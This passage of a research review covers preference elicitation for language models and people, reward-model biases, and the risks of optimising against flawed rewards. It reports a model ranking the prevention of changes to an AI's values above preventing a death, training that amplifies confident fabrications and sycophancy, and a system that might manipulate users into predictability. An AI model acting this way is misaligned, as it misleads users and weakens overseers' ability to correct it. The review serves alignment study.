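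Translating a question or changing its labels leaves the model's task the same. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) changed the task by asking five models to choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no stated purpose. In a related experiment, models compared countries on traits such as culture and democracy. Changing the task significantly affected Llama 3.3 70B's choices in 37% of comparisons, while rephrasing the question did so in 10%.

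For 50 outcomes similar to those in *Utility Engineering*, the rankings from different tasks correlated at 0.96 on average. Much of this agreement comes from differences that nobody would dispute, since almost any model ranks saving a life above receiving money and both above nuclear war. A twin's pattern of answers across questions has the same weakness. Among outcomes about human lives, the average correlation was 0.88, and for one model it fell to 0.42 between the two tasks that differed most. About 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks.

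Exchange rates varied more. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five tasks was 2.47 times the lowest. Noise must account for some of this, since five noisy estimates of the same rate would also differ, but it is unlikely to explain the clearest cases. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other three tasks. It was also the model most sensitive to the task, so a more capable model isn't necessarily more stable.

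Patience shows a similar pattern. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested 30 models on choices between sooner and later rewards. Changing the scenario moved the share of later-reward choices by more than 20 percentage points in some models and hardly at all in others.

Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the task changes what a model prefers or what it infers the user wants. A model writing a Reddit post may choose what would suit Reddit, which would reflect the task's goal and not a general preference.

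### What consistent answers would establish

The test that leaves out a whole task also works for language models. The baseline should be the average utilities of other models, because otherwise a prediction could score well just by capturing preferences that most models share, such as avoiding nuclear war. Unlike with people, the researcher can ask each question in a new conversation, so that earlier questions don't influence the answer, and repeat it until measurement error is negligible. Any remaining disagreement between tasks then comes from the task-specific part, s, or from an error in the choice model.

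A model that passed this test would have a general preference in the statistical sense, and its utilities would help predict its answers in similar tasks. But those utilities might describe a character the model plays rather than the model itself. Mazeika and colleagues also had Llama 3.3 70B answer as various American politicians. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, and those for Sanders and Donald Trump at 0.13. The same model can evidently produce very different preferences, so its preferences under the usual instructions may be stable only because those instructions stay the same.

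Consistent answers also would not show that a model acts on its preferences. Mazeika and colleagues came closer to testing this by asking models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. But these were still only statements, and the models gave up nothing by naming a painting. A more convincing test would give a model a budget and a job to do, then check whether it spends the money as its utilities predict.

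## Using these methods to teach AI systems what people want

An AI assistant often has only a few minutes to learn what a new user wants, and no record of her earlier choices. Developers can have the system ask her questions and adapt to her answers. Or they can ask many people to compare pairs of outputs, train a reward model (a program that scores any output) to predict which ones people prefer, and then train the system to produce outputs that score highly. Well-chosen questions can reduce the number of answers either approach needs. But the system will also act in tasks other than the one in which people gave their answers.

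### How current systems choose their questions

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had GPT-4 question people for five minutes about which articles they like, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or what a valid email address looks like. In this method, which they call generative active task elicitation, GPT-4 predicts the person's judgments of new cases from the transcript, without explicit hidden parameters. GPT-4 also writes the questions. The researchers instruct it to make them informative and easy to answer, but it does not calculate expected information gain.

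For articles and email addresses, open-ended questions led to better predictions than people's own written descriptions, and for the bread they did about as well. The score averaged the improvement over the five minutes, so it rewarded learning early. By the end, the advantage was not always statistically significant.

A language model that improvises its questions can also get stuck on one topic. When Li and colleagues tried Mixtral, an open model, one user mentioned post-apocalyptic fiction in the first answer and got more than ten further questions about it. When the user asked to talk about running instead, Mixtral asked about running as preparation for emergencies.

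Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design*, model taste in images with an explicit choice model that scores each image as a weighted sum of features from CLIP, a network that turns pictures and text into lists of numbers. The weights are the hidden parameters, and the logistic rule, extended to four options, gives the probability of each choice. The program plans its questions in advance to learn the weights that matter most for the kinds of picture the user will request.

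Before hearing any answers, the program treats the four images as equally likely to be chosen. The information a choice gives about one weight is then proportional to the variance of that feature across the images. A choice among four images with sunniness scores of 0, 0, 1 and 1 gives fifty times as much information about a taste for sunshine as a choice among images with scores of 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. In the test, GPT-4.1-mini simulated a user with a given taste. The method correctly predicted about 60% of the simulated user's new choices, compared with 25% for guessing, and needed less data than random questions to reach that accuracy.

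*Cold-Start Personalization via Training-Free Priors from Structured World Models* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers requests where a reply could vary on 20 to 30 criteria, such as tone or level of detail, but each user cares about only two to four. Its method, Pep, first learns from other users' complete profiles which preferences tend to occur together. It then asks a new user about five criteria, choosing each by expected information gain or by how uncertain her answer is, and uses the correlations to infer the rest of her profile. If she rejects a conversational tone, for example, Pep may next ask whether she wants formal definitions. GPT-4.1 then writes a reply to suit the profile.

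Pep scored 80.8% on average, against 68.5% for a language model trained by reinforcement learning to ask the questions. On this scale, 0 is the score of a reply written without any information about the user, and 100 is the score of one written with her full profile, so the figures aren't the share of preferences satisfied. Assuming that she wants what the average user wants, without asking her anything, scores 75.5%. That assumption alone accounts for more than half of Pep's lead over reinforcement learning, and the user's own answers add about five points. Five adaptively chosen questions did as well as six random ones.

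Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, calculate expected information gain for reward models that are neural networks. This requires a posterior over the network's weights, which is normally too large to handle. Even their small network has 4,096 weights between its two hidden layers, so a table of how every pair of them varies together would have over 16 million entries. Their method, PreferenceEKF, works as follows:

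1. Train the network briefly on a few comparisons and record how its weights move.
2. Keep the 200 main directions of movement and track uncertainty only along those, which takes 40,000 entries.
3. Draw 100 networks from the posterior and ask for the comparison with the largest expected information gain.
4. Update the posterior with an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for revising an estimate as measurements arrive, and return to step 3.

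Across 12 simulated control tasks, PreferenceEKF predicted new comparisons at least as well as four alternatives and was about five times as fast as training several separate networks. Simulated robots and other agents trained on the learned rewards performed about as well as those trained on the true rewards, or slightly worse. No method fitted labels from crowd workers well. Zhou and Biyik attribute this to disagreement between the workers, since their method assumes a single annotator.

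| | Who answered | Amount of questioning | What the estimate had to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 388 people, including comparison groups | Five minutes | The person's judgments of new cases in the same domain |
| Schacht and colleagues | GPT-4.1-mini, told which style to prefer | 60 to 300 choices | New choices for the same style |
| Bose and colleagues | Simulated users | Five questions | What the user wanted from the reply to the same problem |
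| Zhou and Biyik | A program following the true reward, with logistic noise | 60 comparisons | New comparisons in the same control task |

None of these tests used an estimate from one kind of task to predict the same person's behaviour in another. The estimates in all four sets of results could therefore largely reflect task-specific behaviour.

### Whether selecting comparisons is worth the effort

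Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found little benefit from active selection when the learner is a pretrained language model. They trained models with up to 7 billion parameters on comparisons between the models' own answers, which other programs judged. Selected comparisons gave no consistent advantage over random ones, and each round of selection took about 20 times as long. Oh and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model needs so little adjustment that random comparisons are informative enough.

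However, they tested only one selection rule, and it doesn't compute expected information gain. It picks the prompts on which the model's answers are most unpredictable, then the pairs of answers whose scores from the model are furthest apart. If two scores differ by 4, the logistic rule gives the higher-scoring answer a 98% chance of winning, so the expected information gain under the model is at most 0.13 bits. The rule may therefore have missed the most informative pairs.

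Zhou and Biyik compared three selection rules. Active selection matched or beat random selection for all five of their methods only when it used expected information gain. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), reward models trained with an active method picked better answers from sets of eight than those trained with rival selection rules, though reward models also judged which answers were better.

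Selecting the comparisons seemed to prevent some failures in the experiments by Oh and colleagues. With random comparisons, one of the base models, Gemma-2B, lost an average of 10 to 12 points on standard benchmarks under two of the judges, because some training runs went badly wrong. With selected comparisons, it lost almost nothing.

### What reward models learn from the rating task

A comparison shows which answer a rater chose but not why. If longer answers win more often, the reward model will score longer answers higher. Raters may have wanted length, taken it as a sign of care, or preferred better-researched answers that happened to be longer. Someone who skims two answers for pay may favour a long one that she would find tiresome if she needed the information. That part of her choice comes from the rating task, and the comparisons alone don't separate it from what she wants in general.

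Length is the best-known source of bias in reward models, but formatting can also bias them. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) studies the effect of the number of paragraphs. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) changed one feature of an answer at a time and compared how often people and reward models preferred the changed version. The mismatch was over 50% for vagueness and jargon, about 15% for structured formatting, and substantial for length and sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them. This suggests that reward models favour these features more than people do.

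Telling raters what to value doesn't guarantee that a reward model fitted to their choices will value it too. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), the language model Gemma compared answers using Claude's constitution, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. A reward model fitted to Gemma's choices still gave sycophancy a positive weight. The proposed remedy is to forbid positive weights on undesirable behaviour. Like the assumption that people usually choose what they prefer, this restriction has to come from outside the data.

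### Why hard optimisation enlarges a small error

Developers usually limit how far training can move a system from its original behaviour. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, use a standard formula for the best policy under such a limit:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(score / κ)

A lower κ weakens the limit, so optimisation is stronger. Suppose 99.9% of a system's answers are sound, and the reward model correctly scores them at 5. The other 0.1% are confident fabrications worth 0, but the reward model scores them at 6.

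| | Share of inventions | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| κ = 1 | 0.3% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| κ = 0.2 | 13% | 5.1 | 4.4 |
| κ = 0.1 | 96% | 6.0 | 0.2 |

Before training, only about one in 500 comparisons is between an invention and a sound answer, so a reward model with this flaw could still predict 99.8% of comparisons correctly. But training favors whatever scores highest, and each extra point multiplies an answer's relative probability by exp(1/κ), which is about 22,000 when κ = 0.1.

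The damage also depends on how often the system invents answers before training. If only one answer in a billion were invented beforehand, the share after training at κ = 0.1 would be only 0.002%. The same reward model, with the same test result, would therefore be harmless for this system but disastrous for the other.

Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this for attempts to correct a reward model. A correction may remove a bias, shift it to another feature, or go too far and make the system worse. No score computed on a fixed set of test answers can always distinguish these outcomes, even if the testers know the true value of every answer in the set.

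They also produced such a shift in a real system by training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a reward model and, in some runs, subtracting points for length. With the strongest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (word fragments), as intended. But the model's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the drop.

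Their explanation is that a length penalty discourages hedging, and reward models tend to favour answers that sound confident. The experiment doesn't establish that this was the only cause, because a shorter answer also leaves less room for reasoning.

A correction can also look successful on average and fail in individual cases. Lamparth and colleagues re-examined a published method for removing the correlation between length and reward. Across all prompts in one test set, it reduced the average size of the correlation from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter answers, and for three of them this bias was larger than the original one. *One Bias After Another* (2026) also reports signs of overcorrection in reward models trained to ignore length.

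Oh and colleagues saw a cruder failure when they trained models to score well with a weak judge. By that judge's scores, the trained models' answers often beat the original model's more than 90% of the time, but their accuracy on standard benchmarks sometimes fell by over 10%.

### The alignment argument

Researchers in AI alignment try to make AI systems do what people want, and results like these support a general argument for separating people's preferences from quirks of the rating task. Training makes a system pursue an estimate of what people want, and that estimate contains both. The harder the system is trained and the wider its range of actions, the more situations it reaches where following the quirks would lead it to act differently from following the preferences. Developers should separate the two before they build a powerful system on the estimate.

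The argument assumes that the system needs general preferences. A news recommender only has to predict which articles someone will want to read, and a five-minute interview can help with that without revealing anything else about her. General preferences may also predict poorly what she wants in a particular task. Bose and colleagues point out that the same user may want rigour in mathematics and intuition in biology, so their system starts from scratch with each problem. On the earlier estimates for discounting, a perfect measure of people's patience with money would correlate at only 0.44 with their patience for something else. An ordinary measure taken in the new task, with a reliability of 0.8, would correlate with that patience at 0.89.

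But a system can't always take that measure. An agent that spends hours working for someone makes many decisions she will never review, and it may be unable to undo some of them. Even a system with a single job doesn't stay within the situations its developers tested, because training changes the answers it gives. In the table of inventions, the reward model was reliable on the answers people had compared, but training made other answers common, and the model was unreliable on those.

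A narrow tool under close supervision can probably work without an estimate of people's general preferences. An agent with wide discretion needs that estimate as a starting guess, but an estimate of how much people's preferences vary between tasks may be even more useful, because it indicates when the agent should ask people what they want.

### Identification or continued correction

Developers could also keep the system uncertain about what people want and correct it as it goes along, without trying to resolve that uncertainty completely. One reason to prefer this is that nobody can identify a reward function from behaviour without assumptions about how people act on it, so a plan that requires identification may never be finished. Amin and colleagues proved a limit on serious mistakes, which illustrates how correction can succeed without identifying the reward function.

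Errors also become easier to find once a system starts to act on them. In the example, the share of comparisons that pair an invented answer with a sound one rises from one in 500 before training to more than one in five after training at κ = 0.2. Developers who train gently, collect new comparisons and repeat the process would soon have plenty of evidence of the flaw.

Uncertainty about what the user wants gives the system a reason to accept correction. Suppose an assistant thinks there is an 80% chance that a booking would be worth £100 to its user and a 20% chance that it would cost her £300. Booking without asking is worth £20 on average. Asking first is worth £70, after subtracting £10 for the interruption, because she can refuse a bad booking. If the assistant is 99% sure she wants the booking, booking without asking is worth £96 and asking first only £89, so it books without asking.

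The calculation also shows how this approach can fail. If the assistant is 99% sure when it should be 80% sure, it stops asking and gives up £50 per booking. A learner that ignores task-specific behaviour makes this kind of error. Of the methods that Zhou and Biyik tested, PreferenceEKF had the smallest average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, but they measured this gap on comparisons from the task the method had learned.

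Correction also requires someone to notice the mistake. Bose and colleagues give the example of a pregnant woman who asks what to take for a headache and doesn't know that ibuprofen could harm her fetus. She would have no reason to object to a reply that recommended it. New labels don't help if the person or program giving them misses the same mistakes. In the experiments by Oh and colleagues, the judges labelled new answers throughout training, and models still deteriorated while the weak judge rated them highly. The length penalty shows that fixing one fault can create another, which the next round must then correct.

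Correction therefore requires less knowledge than identification, but still some. Lamparth and colleagues prove that testers can tell the outcomes of a correction apart if they examine the system's output before and after it. Testers must also track other features that might change and have a measure of whether the answers really improved. That measure is a partial account of what people want, and a shift to an untracked feature would go unnoticed. Correction is most convincing where mistakes are visible, reversible and minor.

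### Whether questioning changes preferences

If people construct preferences when someone asks for them, as Slovic argued, a system that questions its users may change what it is trying to measure. Li and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing how often people approved of each test item after answering GPT-4's questions and after writing their own description. They saw no difference.

This is reassuring mainly about large changes in average opinion. For the articles and the bread, about 90 people had answered GPT-4's questions and about 30 had written a description, so if opinion on an item was evenly divided, a difference of 20 percentage points could have been due to chance. Comparing averages would also miss the effect if questioning moved some people towards approval and others away from it. And the comparison group had just spent five minutes describing their preferences, which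 may itself have changed those preferences.

Some influence may be desirable. Participants said the questions raised considerations they hadn't thought of, and some people who described their rules for email addresses then judged actual addresses in ways that didn't match those rules. A good question can help someone notice such a mismatch. Telling the pregnant woman about ibuprofen would change her choice of medicine, and she would presumably be glad of it.

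But a system rewarded for predicting people correctly can succeed either by learning what they think or by making them easier to predict, and its score doesn't show which it did. Even without such an incentive, an interviewer like Mixtral could lead a user to overestimate her interest in disasters by asking about nothing else.

A better experiment would question the same people before and after:

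1. Each person judges half of the test items.
2. The experimenter randomly assigns her to an adaptive interview on the topic, a fixed set of questions on it, or a conversation about something else.
3. She judges the other half of the items.
4. She judges new items a week later.

If the adaptive group changes more than the fixed group, the selection of questions caused the difference. The last step matters because Simon and colleagues found that shifts during a decision can fade within a week, whereas someone who has learned a relevant fact should keep her new opinion.

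### Who chooses the situations

Developers make most of the decisions about which situations to test. Li and colleagues wrote the 28 scenarios about stolen bread and the 54 email addresses themselves. Bose and colleagues removed every criterion that appeared in at least 10% of tasks, to focus their test on what is particular to each task. But wishes that recur across many tasks are the best candidates for general preferences, so their benchmark leaves out much of what researchers would need to study whether preferences carry over from one task to another.

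There are good reasons to let developers, or the learner itself, decide. They can create dangerous situations that ordinary use would hardly ever produce, and they can give everyone the same test. A learner can also work out which questions it would learn the most from, which users can't do for it.

But its calculation covers only the possibilities in its model, and developers may overlook the same things when testing a system as when building it. The correction for length passed its test because it was built to remove the correlation that the test measured. Outsiders are more likely to check for other problems, and users know which decisions matter in their own lives, though they can't easily foresee what a new system will be able to do.

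Dividing the work would keep most of both advantages. The learner could choose the questions used to fit the model, while people with no stake in the result choose the tests, using both users' real decisions and the trained system's outputs. For reward models, Lamparth and colleagues recommend trying each correction on at least two systems of different origins and reporting any changes in length, confidence and sycophancy. None of the 30 published works they reviewed on correcting such biases reported enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias rather than moved it elsewhere.
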